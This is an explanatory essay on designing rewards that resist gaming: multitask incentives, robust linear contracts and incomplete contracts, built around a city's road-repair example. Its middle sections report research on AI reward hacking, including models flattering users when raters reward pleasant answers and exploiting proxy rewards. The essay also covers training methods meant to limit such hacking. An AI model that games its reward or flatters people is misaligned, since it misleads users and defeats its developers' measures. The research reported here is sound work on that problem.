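Many companies keep their rules secret and refit them when performance drops. On accuracy alone, the hidden standard rules did better in Kenya than the disclosed adjusted rules, with an error of $3.78 compared with $4.13. People who did not know the formula often guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the formula rewarded.

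But these participants had little chance to work out the rules. The researchers never gave them a hidden rule for a characteristic whose formula they had already seen. Real borrowers can experiment for months and share what they learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. So a secret rule may look accurate until it suddenly fails.

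Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest applicant to challenge a mistake or learn what to improve, and it favours people who can afford to investigate the rule. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions. In the Kenyan experiment, publishing the rule would have increased the typical error by about 35 cents. For loans or public benefits, that seems a reasonable trade-off for a rule that people can check.

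A designer can randomise rewards openly by publishing the odds. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied how random rewards can reduce gaming when an agent has more than one task and only the agent knows which is easier. Suppose a road firm has ten hours to divide between potholes and drains. If the city pays $100 an hour for either, the firm will spend all ten hours on whichever it finds easier. The city could instead announce that it will toss a coin after the work is done and pay $200 an hour for only potholes or only drains. The firm would then get either $2,000 or nothing if it did only one job, but $1,000 for certain if it split its time equally. A firm that dislikes risk may well split its time.

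This works only if the agent dislikes risk, and an agent that bears more risk may ask for higher pay. An agent that doesn't mind risk responds only to the average reward. In Frankel and Kartik's example, if the designer replaced the slope of 0.59 with a coin toss between 0 and 1.18, such an agent would game just as much. The designer's decisions would be worse with either slope.

A random decision can still help where a strict pass mark would make one extra point very valuable. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg argued in 2019 that random acceptance can make classification more accurate and reduce spending on manipulation. The city could raise a firm's chance of being hired by four percentage points for each inspection point, from 0% at a score of 58 to 100% at 83. An extra point would then be worth $120 on average, so no firm would pay $150 or $300 for it. Firms would stop manipulating their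 scores, but the city would be choosing by lottery among those scoring between 58 and 83, and two equally good firms could get different results. Whether this is better than a pass mark depends on how many firms are in that range. A lottery would probably be easier to defend for deciding which streets to inspect than for deciding who gets the work.

Manheim also lists combining several measures as a remedy. In Frankel and Kartik's model, suppose that the city replaces one score with the average of four that reflect quality equally well, and that gaming each score has a separate cost. Each score now has a quarter of the weight, so a firm games it a quarter as much, and the effect of gaming on the final decision also falls to a quarter. The city can then use a slope of 0.91, and its loss falls from 0.29 to about 0.05.

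This calculation is optimistic because one trick may affect several measures. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Adding measures helps most when people would need a different trick to manipulate each one.

Choosing the measure after the work is done has an effect similar to a coin toss if the choice is random. To guard against favouritism by officials, the city can publish the possible measures in advance and draw one in public.

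### What the method needs

To train the rule, the designer has to know the true value of the goal for at least some cases. In Kenya, the researchers asked participants about their income before the payments began. A city that wants to predict how long repairs will last could follow a sample of streets for several years.

The designer also needs a list of the behaviours that people might change and an estimate of what each change costs them. Measuring those costs by randomly paying people to change one behaviour at a time is slow and expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still removed most of the error added by disclosing the income rule, but it made no real difference for intelligence.

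*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised 2023), an earlier version of the study, simulated the effect of wrong estimates. When the designer thought manipulation was twice as costly as it was and ignored links between behaviours, the adjusted rule's squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with almost 4,000 for the standard rule.

A new way of gaming is more dangerous because it can make a behaviour easy to change when the designer has been relying on it being hard to change. One survey respondent, imagining being paid for each second of a call, said they would ring a friend and leave both phones connected all day. In the experiment's estimates, average call length was almost impossible to change, but a rule that relied on it would have been easy to exploit if this trick had spread.

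As a rough illustration from Frankel and Kartik's example, if a new trick makes data twice as easy to manipulate and the designer keeps her slope of 0.59, her loss rises from 0.29 to 0.65. With the fixed-point slope of 0.68, her loss rises from 0.32 to 0.97, hardly better than ignoring the data. A flatter rule therefore offers some protection against tricks the designer doesn't know about, even if she chose it with only known tricks in mind. Once she learns of the new trick, she can lower the slope to about 0.42 and reduce her loss to 0.46.

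The designer may not learn quickly that costs have changed. The method can re-estimate them while a rule is in use, but only if she keeps varying the rule at random and watching how people respond. This means deliberately treating some people slightly differently, which may be hard to justify for loans or public benefits.

*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a designer who knows only some of the ways people can change their data. She judges each rule by how badly it could perform across all possible actions, including those she has never thought of. Linear rules perform best by this standard. She no longer has to estimate how much effort or money every trick takes, but she may give up some accuracy to guard against tricks that nobody ever uses.

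## The case for weak incentives when part of the goal goes unmeasured

If a city pays a road firm for repairing potholes but not for clearing storm drains, the firm can let the drains clog even while it does every repair well and reports it truthfully. Honest bidding and a tamper-resistant score would not help, because the firm has not lied or altered any data. Some economists therefore advise cities in such cases to pay a smaller bonus for potholes, or a flat fee with no bonus.

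### How a reward draws effort away from other tasks

The standard argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed salary. Most earlier models could not represent this worry because they gave the agent only one task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent has several tasks that may compete for the same time and attention.

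Suppose potholes and drains matter equally to the city, and the value of the work on each is the square root of the effort the firm puts into it. The firm has one unit of effort to divide. An even split produces a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41. If the firm gives potholes a weight of 1 and drains a weight of 0.5, perhaps because it takes some pride in its work, it will maximise √e₁ + 0.5√e₂, where e₁ is the effort spent on potholes and e₂ the effort spent on drains. It does this by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, so potholes get 0.8 and drains get 0.2, and the total value to the city falls to 1.34. With weights of 1 and 0.1, potholes get 99% of the effort and the value falls to 1.09.

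Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. The agent receives a salary plus α for each unit of the measured task, and the designer can't measure the other task at all. If the agent does some of both, the best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the designer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly effort on each task becomes more burdensome to the agent as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects the burden of doing more of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the measure. A larger value of either reduces the reward, because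 a bonus based on a noisy measure makes the agent's income depend on luck.

If the measure has no error, only the top line matters. Suppose an extra hour on potholes is worth $100 to the city but leads the firm to spend 36 fewer minutes on drains, where work is also worth $100 an hour. The best bonus is then $40 an hour, which is the $100 gained minus the $60 lost. It would be $100 if pothole work had no effect on drain work, and zero if each hour on potholes replaced an hour on drains. If the two jobs helped each other, perhaps because crews could clear a drain while repairing the road beside it, the bonus should be more than $100.

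Sometimes the best contract has no bonus. For example, a homeowner may be able to measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. If any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed, a fixed fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the builder willingly does a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how they divide it between speed and care, so they divide it as the homeowner wishes.

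A field experiment in Chinese factories gives the theory some support. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers a bonus for quantity and sent inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. The workers produced more at the expense of quality, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with a flat base salary. Workers whose base pay already depended on output may have been sacrificing quality before the bonus was introduced.

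### When the measure responds to the wrong effort

A single measure can also reward useful and useless work alike. The economist George Baker found in 1992 that a measure's worth depends on whether the actions that improve it are the ones that serve the goal.

Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a simple case in which two activities raise the measure equally but only one has value. Suppose the city pays for smooth streets, and the firm can smooth them by rebuilding the roadbed or by spreading a thin sealant that soon wears off. Each unit of either activity raises the smoothness score by one point, but only rebuilding benefits the city, by 1 per unit. If the cost of each activity is half the square of the amount done, a firm paid α per point will do α units of each. The city gains α, the work costs α², and the net benefit is α − α².

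A reward of α = 1 would be right for a perfect measure, but here it gives a net benefit of zero because the cost of useless sealing cancels the gain from rebuilding. The best reward is 0.5, which gives a net benefit of 0.25. If the city could pay for rebuilding alone, the net benefit would be 0.5.

The same calculation works for any number of activities. Their effects on the measure form one vector, and their effects on the goal form another. If the angle between the vectors is θ, the best reward on an error-free measure achieves a share cos²θ of the ideal net benefit. In the example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so the share is one half.

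As with causal Goodhart, past correlation can be a poor guide to this angle, since a mild winter may leave streets both smoother and longer-lasting. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) therefore rates measures on both distortion and risk. An exact count of sealed streets might well be a worse basis for pay than a rough survey of how long repairs last.

Holmstrom discusses Wells Fargo, an American bank that strongly rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. As the sales targets became harder to meet, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools.

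### A distortion index for AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems trained with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They assume that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, its effort is limited, and tools interact when an agent uses them together. From the first four assumptions, they conclude that any such agent will put too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out.

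Let w_i be the value of quality dimension i to the designer, and r_i the reward for it. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent has absorbed from the designer. The distortion index compares the weight the agent gives each dimension with the weight the designer would give it:

- D_i = λr_i/w_i + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers the dimension
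- D_i = 1 − λ if it does not.

With λ = 0.5 and every r_i and w_i equal to 1, the index is 1 for covered dimensions and 0.5 for the others, the same weights as in the first road example. With λ = 0.9, the weights are 1 and 0.1.

Wang and Huang point out that developers can often calculate r_i directly from the reward model before they release a system, whereas employers can rarely see as precisely what a bonus scheme rewards. Developers can ask experts or users to estimate w_i. For example, if human raters prefer pleasant answers to uncomfortable truths, the index will be higher for user satisfaction than for accuracy, and developers can expect the model to flatter people.

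The index is useful for ranking dimensions. When total effort is fixed, whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang instead treat a value of 1 as the dividing line, which is wrong in this case. In the two-task example, if λ is 0.5 and the reward on the measured task is 0.5, that task's index is 0.75. By their rule it should get too little effort, but it gets 69% of the total because the other task's index is only 0.5.

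Developers also have to list the dimensions before they can calculate anything. OpenAI could have checked how much its scorer favoured goblins, but only if someone had thought to.

Wang and Huang's other main claim is that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one to the other. Suppose each tool adds one dimension, one pair in ten adds another, and developers write one check per tool. The checks then cover 51% of the 39 dimensions with 20 tools, but 9% of the 2,190 dimensions with 200 tools.

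This is a good reason to expect evaluators to fall behind, but a count of dimensions doesn't show how much value is at stake, because most of the new pairs might hardly matter. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and testing whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they do not report having run this test.

### Whether the distortion is inevitable

A single overall score distorts nothing if it gives every dimension its true weight, because it then rewards improvement in the direction the designer wants. Wang and Huang argue that such a score controls only one direction of improvement and leaves the rest unchecked, but their proof excludes the case of true weights by assuming that some dimensions get no reward at all. In practice nobody knows the true weights exactly, so some distortion is likely. Its size depends on how well the score lines up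 with the goal, as Baker argued.

Their model also allows a much simpler remedy, which is to reduce the rewards on covered dimensions. As these rewards fall towards zero, every index approaches 1 − λ, so the agent's weights become proportional to the designer's and the distortion disappears. In the two-task example with λ = 0.5, cutting the reward from 1 to 0.2 raises the value from 1.34 to 1.408, close to the maximum of 1.414. The designer loses nothing by cutting the reward because the agent always uses all of its fixed effort budget.

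Few employers could count on that. A fixed budget may fairly describe the computing power an AI system has for one answer, but training also uses rewards to teach the model how to do the task. A developer who removed those rewards might be left with a well-balanced model that could do very little.

Suppose instead that the road firm chooses how hard to work, and its cost is half the square of its total effort. Output on each task is still the square root of the effort put into it, and each unit of output is worth 1 to the city. The firm cares somewhat about both tasks for its own reasons, and the city can add a bonus of 0.6 per unit of output on potholes.

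| Firm's own motive for each task | Bonus for potholes | Pothole output | Drain output | Total value | Value minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

The bonus is worthwhile for the firm with little motive of its own, even though drain output falls by about two-thirds. The same bonus does slightly more harm than good for the more motivated firm, while a bonus of 0.2 would raise the final figure to 0.89. A firm with no motive of its own would do nothing for a flat fee, so the case for weak incentives depends heavily on how much the agent would do without a bonus.

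### What weak incentives cost

Community health workers in Pakistan's Haripur district had secure jobs and flat pay, and were supposed to visit every household once a month. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, found that only 35.3% of households in the comparison group received a visit in a given month. Khan randomly assigned workers in 710 communities to different treatments, including a bonus of up to 2.9% of their salary for visiting more households. The bonus raised the share of households visited by 9.7 percentage points and had no detectable effect on other tasks, such as checking pregnant women and children. If the workers had only a fixed amount of effort to give, they would have had to cut back elsewhere.

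Other workers received no bonus but attended three monthly sessions about the purpose of their job, with a video from the district's health officer and a group or private discussion. Their visits rose by 5.7 points, less than with the bonus, but their performance on other tasks also improved, by 0.125 standard deviations. Among workers who received both the bonus and the sessions, visits rose by 7.1 points and performance on other tasks improved by 0.135 standard deviations. They gave up some of the bonus they could have earned and spent more time on mothers' and children's health.

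This is strong evidence that a designer can sometimes strengthen an agent's own motives. It also makes the choice between a bonus and flat pay less stark, although bonuses may weaken those motives in some settings. The sessions may work less well for people who never cared about the purpose of their job.

### What can take the place of a bonus

An employer can split up the work. If one crew fills potholes and another clears drains, the city can pay the pothole crew by results and the drain crew a salary, and neither crew has a reason to neglect one job for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that even when two workers are identical, it is best to give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest. Splitting the work doesn't help when the same person is responsible for both qualities, such as the speed and care of a single repair.

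Restrictions on outside activities can also replace a bonus. Suppose a crew's time is worth $100 an hour to the city, and the crew can repair private driveways during the working week. If the city's bonus is $60 an hour, the crew will take driveway jobs until another hour of them is worth only $60. That might be four hours a week. The jobs would be worth $450 to the crew and the time would be worth $400 to the city, so the city should allow them. If the bonus falls to $20, the crew might spend eight hours on driveways. The jobs would then be worth $610 to the crew and the time $800 to the city, so a ban would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom see many bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure and reward. But a ban also rules out some outside work that would have been worth more than the time it took.

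The designer can instead give the agent a stake in whatever is hardest to measure. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King have let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus on sales or profit. Franchisees also gain if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so they have a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. A manager with the same share of sales but no stake in the restaurant's future would be more tempted to do so. Similarly, the city could make a firm pay for all repairs to a road for ten years, and then safely offer it a stronger reward for finishing quickly. But the firm would bear the risk of bad winters, and would probably charge for it.

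Taking away a bonus doesn't always remove the pressure it created. Holmstrom points out that employees also work to impress the people who can promote them, and that a change in accounting alone can greatly affect what they do. If the city pays its road managers a flat salary but promotes whoever reports the most filled potholes, they will probably still neglect the drains. Promotion by seniority would reduce that pressure, but it would also give good managers less reason to stand out.

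## The case for rewards that hold up against unknown actions

To set the best bonus for potholes, a city has to know how much drain work the firm will drop for each extra hour on potholes. To adjust an inspection score for resealing, it has to know what resealing costs. But contractors usually know their trade better than the city does, and they may be able to do things the city doesn't know about, which Gabriel Carroll calls "tricks up his sleeve" in *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013). Some economists therefore look for the reward that leaves the designer best off in the worst case, whatever the agent turns out to be able to do.

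### What a share of the savings guarantees

The standard model comes from *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015). The designer knows some of the agent's possible actions and accepts that any others may exist. Each action has a cost to the agent and produces an output, which may depend partly on luck. The designer sees the output but not the action, so the payment can depend only on the output. Both sides care about average profit and don't mind risk. The designer doesn't guess how likely each unknown action is. She judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest average profit it could leave her with across every set of actions that includes the ones she knows.

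Suppose a contractor looks after the city's roads, and the output is the fall in the city's yearly bill for road repairs and damaged wheels. The city knows of one method, which saves it $100,000 and costs the contractor $25,000. The city offers the contractor half of any savings.

With the known method, the contractor receives $50,000 and makes a profit of $25,000. It will switch to another method only if that is at least as profitable. Costs can't be negative, so its payment under the new method must be at least $25,000. The city keeps a dollar for every dollar it pays, so it also gets at least $25,000. In the worst case, the contractor has a free method that saves $50,000, and each side gets exactly $25,000.

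More generally, if the known method produces an output of Y at a cost of c and the agent's share is α, the guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) × (αY − c).

The first part is what the designer keeps for each dollar she pays, and the second is the agent's profit from the known method. The best share is √(c/Y), which is one half in this example, and it guarantees the designer (√Y − √c)².

The city could instead pay a $30,000 bonus if savings reach $50,000. If the contractor uses the known method, the city keeps $70,000, but the contractor's profit is now only $5,000. Suppose a supplier offers the contractor free samples of an untested sealant, which saves the city $50,000 one time in six and otherwise does nothing. The contractor would also earn $5,000 on average from the sealant, and would prefer it if the odds were slightly better. The city would keep $20,000 one time in six, or about $3,300 on average.

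| Contract | City's gain if the contractor uses the known method | City's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% share | $75,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 bonus for saving $50,000 | $70,000 | $3,300 |
| 40% share | $60,000 | $22,500 |
| 50% share | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 60% share | $40,000 | $23,300 |

With a 25% share, the contractor only breaks even on the known method, so almost any free trick would tempt it away. Guarding against unknown tricks therefore requires a stronger reward than the known method alone does. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended weaker rewards because their measure left out part of the goal, whereas Carroll assumes the output includes everything the designer cares about.

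If the city knows several methods, it should design the contract around the one with the highest √Y − √c. By this measure, a method that saves $64,000 and costs $4,000 is better than the one that costs $25,000, even though the more expensive method creates a larger net benefit. The $4,000 method lets the city guarantee itself $36,000 by paying a 25% share.

Carroll also assumes limited liability, which means that the agent never has to pay the designer. Without this assumption, the contractor could promise the city $75,000 a year and keep all the savings. The city would get the whole net benefit of the known method whatever the contractor did. But if the savings fell below $75,000, the contractor would have to make up the difference, and a small firm might go bankrupt before doing so.

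### Why no other fixed contract does better

The bonus illustrates Carroll's proof. On a graph of payment against savings, the bonus is a flat line at zero that jumps to $30,000 when savings reach $50,000. A straight line from the origin to the top of that jump represents a 60% share of the savings. If the city replaces the bonus with this share, the contractor receives at least as much as before at every level of savings, and its profit from the known method rises from $5,000 to $35,000. The city still keeps at least 40 cents for every 60 cents it pays, the same as its worst ratio under the bonus. The city's guarantee therefore rises from $3,300 to $23,300.

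Carroll proved that a line like this exists for any contract worth considering. If the line starts above zero, the designer can remove the fixed part of the payment, which saves money without changing what the agent prefers to do. So no contract without randomness has a better guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output. This remains true if the designer must promise the agent a minimum profit. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts does not raise the guarantee. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that linear contracts give the best guarantee under a broad range of assumptions.

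The same approach can apply to paying for information. A proper scoring rule may not pay a forecaster enough to make research worthwhile. The city could instead give an engineer a share of the benefit from the decision it makes on her advice. Carroll found that the best guarantee comes from a variation in which the expert also names the best option from a shorter list, and her pay depends on how well that option would have turned out.

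### Drawing the share at random

The city can raise its guarantee by tossing a coin. Suppose the contractor gets 40% of the savings for heads and 60% for tails, and sees the result before choosing a method. Under a fixed half share, the worst case was a free method that saves $50,000. With the coin toss, the contractor prefers that method only after heads, when it would earn $20,000 from the free method and $15,000 from the known one. After tails, it would earn $30,000 from the free method and $35,000 from the known one. The city therefore gets $30,000 after heads and $40,000 after tails, or $35,000 on average. A free method has to save about $58,300 for the contractor to choose it after both heads and tails, and the city then gets about $29,200 on average. This is the lowest average that any set of methods can leave the city.

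Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, worked out the best way to randomise. Every contract in the draw is still a simple share of output, and the guarantee is the highest value of

(αY − c) / (−ln(1 − α))

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the city draws a share between 0% and about 62%, with larger shares somewhat more likely, and its guarantee rises from $25,000 to about $38,200. If the known method cost $90,000 instead, randomising would raise the guarantee from about $260 to $2,040, almost eight times as much. The factor grows without limit as the cost approaches the output, although both guarantees shrink towards zero.

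Unlike Ederer, Holden and Meyer's random rewards for an agent with two tasks, a randomly drawn share doesn't require an agent who dislikes risk, because the contractor knows its share before it starts work. But the draw must not affect which methods are available to the contractor. Randomising may not help if the contractor can look for new tricks after seeing its share, and a contract that runs for several years gives it plenty of time to do so.

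The best draw also costs the city money if the contractor has no tricks. About 30% of the time, it gives the contractor a share below 25%, so the known method would lose the contractor money and it would do nothing. This lowers the city's average to $38,200, compared with $50,000 from a fixed half share. The coin toss between 40% and 60% avoids this problem because it also averages $50,000 when the contractor uses the known method.

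### When the agent can keep searching

In Carroll's model the agent chooses only one action, but a researcher can often try one idea, look at the result and try another. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025) found in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* that linear contracts no longer have the best guarantee when the agent can search this way.

Suppose the city hires a laboratory to develop longer-lasting asphalt. The city knows of one recipe, which is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or nothing. Testing it costs the lab $10,000. The lab may also have other ideas, and it hands over the best result it finds.

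The best fixed share for the lab is 40%. Suppose the lab finds, at no cost, a safe improvement worth slightly more than $50,000. If it stops there, it earns just over $20,000. Testing the recipe would raise its pay to $40,000 half the time, an average gain of slightly less than $10,000, so the test isn't worth its cost. The lab stops, and the city keeps about $30,000.

Suppose the city keeps the first $80,000 of value and the lab keeps the rest. This works like a debt the lab must repay before it earns anything. The lab would get nothing for a $50,000 improvement, so it has no reason to stop there. Testing the recipe earns it $20,000 half the time, which just covers the cost. A slightly smaller debt would make the test clearly worthwhile. The city's guarantee is $40,000, the whole net benefit of the known recipe. If the lab finds something good enough that it stops before testing the recipe,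 the city gets $80,000.

If the lab could make only one choice, the same debt contract would guarantee the city nothing, because the lab might choose a free idea with a tiny chance of a huge prize, which would probably leave the city with nothing. When the lab can keep searching, it can try that idea and still test the recipe afterward. The best contract therefore depends on which unknown actions the designer worries about. A share protects her against a reckless gamble, and a debt protects her against an agent who settles too early for a modest result.

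### When the output is only a measure

Paying the contractor a share of the savings protects the city only if the savings come from better streets. The contractor could instead make the claim form for damaged wheels so long that drivers give up. The city's bill might fall by $100,000 and the contractor would collect $50,000, but the streets would be no better and drivers would pay for their own wheels. The guarantee still holds for the recorded savings, but not for the street quality the city wanted. When the shared output is only a measure of what the city wants, the contract also rewards the contractor for errors in that measure.

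Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases where an agent could gain a lot from a harmful action, such as stealing the output. A share of the road bill also does not cover outcomes that nobody could describe in advance.

Random error is easier to deal with than unknown actions. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) considers a designer who knows the average result of each action but not how widely results vary around it, and finds that linear contracts again have the best guarantee. This result doesn't cover a trick the city has never heard of, because the city doesn't know the trick's average effect.

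*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents Max-Min, an AI training method intended to protect against errors in the measure. The method starts with a reference policy, an existing pattern of behaviour that the designer can observe, and assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions this policy produces. It then trains the AI to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that fits this correlation.

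If both rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case reward is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

P is the AI's average proxy reward, and D measures how far its behaviour differs from the reference policy. The first term is the improvement the designer can expect from the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The second is the loss if the rest of the true reward is as unfavourable as possible to the AI's changes in behaviour. For example, if r is 0.6 and P is 1, the worst-case reward is 0.2 when D is 1.25, but −0.2 when D is 2. The same proxy score is therefore less reassuring if the AI had to change its behaviour more to get it.

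This guarantee holds only if r is right and the AI never does anything that the reference policy would not do. If it does, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. A trick like eating the yellow mold in NetHack could easily be such a case. The training discourages unfamiliar behaviour, whereas Carroll's contract lets the contractor use new methods and gives the city a share of the benefit.

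Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy. They tested both on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language model. They defined a true reward for each test but did not use it in training. For the language model, a small model's grades served as the proxy and a larger model's grades as the true reward. In the table, the reference policy would score 0. The worst cases in the table exclude behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

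| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five tests, but a lower true reward in three. Some of the difference came from how carefully each method estimated D. When the researchers trained ORPO's estimate as thoroughly as Max-Min's, ORPO's true reward was no higher than Max-Min's in any of the four simulations.

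The results depend heavily on r, which designers rarely know. In the traffic simulation, the researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and seven produced a lower true reward than the reference policy. The value 0.3, which had the best worst case, was one of the two that did better. A designer who can check the true reward on a sample of cases could estimate r directly.

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

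Planning for the worst case can mean giving up a lot in ordinary cases. In the road example, if the contractor uses the known method, the bonus leaves the city $20,000 better off than a half share. If the contractor has the free sealant, which works slightly more than one time in six, the bonus leaves the city with about $3,300, while a half share leaves it with $50,000. The bonus is better on average if the chance of such a trick is below 30%. A city with good reason to think the chance is 5% should probably pay the bonus. The half share's guarantee is most useful when the city has no sensible way to estimate that chance.

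Carroll shows that a linear contract, possibly with a fixed payment added, still has the best guarantee when the designer sets a minimum cost for each level of output. This minimum rules out free methods with a large output, which a critic might consider unrealistic. The designer also doesn't have to imagine a huge number of unknown actions, because the guarantee is the same if she considers only one addition to the actions she knows. But that addition could be almost anything, and the result may fail if she considers only actions similar to the ones she knows.

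A designer who knows more can lose a lot by sticking to a linear contract. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports that the worst-case gap between a linear contract and the optimal one grows in proportion to the number of possible actions.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the gap between what the designer gets and the best she could have got in the same case. A case in which every rule does badly then has less influence on her choice. Liu and colleagues suggest this approach for an unknown r, but they have not tested it.

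They did test a narrower set of possible true rewards, limited to weighted sums of features the designer can list, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This version of their method raised the true reward from 12.7 to 16.5 in the traffic simulation and from 1.3 to 3.7 in the pandemic one. But its worst case across the original, wider set fell from −268 to −11,900 in traffic and from −63 to −682,000 in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. When the researchers added that cost to the list of features after training, the worst case within the narrower set fell from 0.65 to −0.17, slightly below the reference policy.

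## The case for leaving the objective open to revision

Paying a contractor a share of the savings protects a city only against harm that shows up in its bill. If the patching compound kills the fish in the river, someone needs the authority to stop the work, however well the city designed the reward. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory around this problem, which expects contracts to have gaps and asks who should have the right to decide what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover.

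### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that he and Grossman began in 1983 by asking why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They concluded that ownership determines who has the right to decide whatever the contract omits, which economists call a residual control right. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

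The two sides can still renegotiate, but the owner can demand payment for agreeing. A party that expects to pay later may invest less now. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a road firm can buy a $60,000 paving machine that works only with a fine asphalt mix from the plant next door. With that mix, the machine would save the firm $100,000. The supply contract doesn't specify how fine the mix must be, so the plant's owner can deliver a coarse mix and demand extra money for the fine one, which costs no more to make. If the firm and the owner split the $100,000 equally, as in Grossman and Hart's model, the firm gets only $50,000 back from a $60,000 machine. The firm foresees this and doesn't buy the machine.

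If the firm owned the plant, it could order the fine mix and keep the whole $100,000. But the plant's manager could also find a way to save $50,000 in fuel, with effort that would cost her the equivalent of $30,000. She would make that effort if she owned the plant, because she would keep the whole saving. As the firm's employee, she would need permission to change the process, and if the firm demanded half the saving in return, she would get only $25,000 and wouldn't make the effort.

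| Arrangement | Firm buys the machine | Manager cuts fuel use | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the plant | No | Yes | $20,000 |
| Firm owns the plant | Yes | No | $40,000 |
| Complete contract | Yes | Yes | $60,000 |

The firm should therefore buy the plant. If the machine saved only $75,000, its net benefit would be $15,000 and the manager should keep the plant. When neither side can write its investment into the contract, control should generally go to the side whose investment matters more. The firm can't get the full $60,000 by promising to interfere only over the mix, because residual rights cover decisions that nobody could list in advance. Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory in 1999 with a contract that would, in principle, make ownership unnecessary.

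Control also affects how far an agent can exploit a gap. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied American contracts with private prison companies, which cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave large gaps over the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring unskilled guards without breaking its contract. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid this. The economists cite evidence of more violence in private prisons, although the prisons may differ in other ways. But a private warden has more reason to develop better rehabilitation programmes, so they think private provision could suit halfway houses. They see a weak case for it in maximum security prisons.

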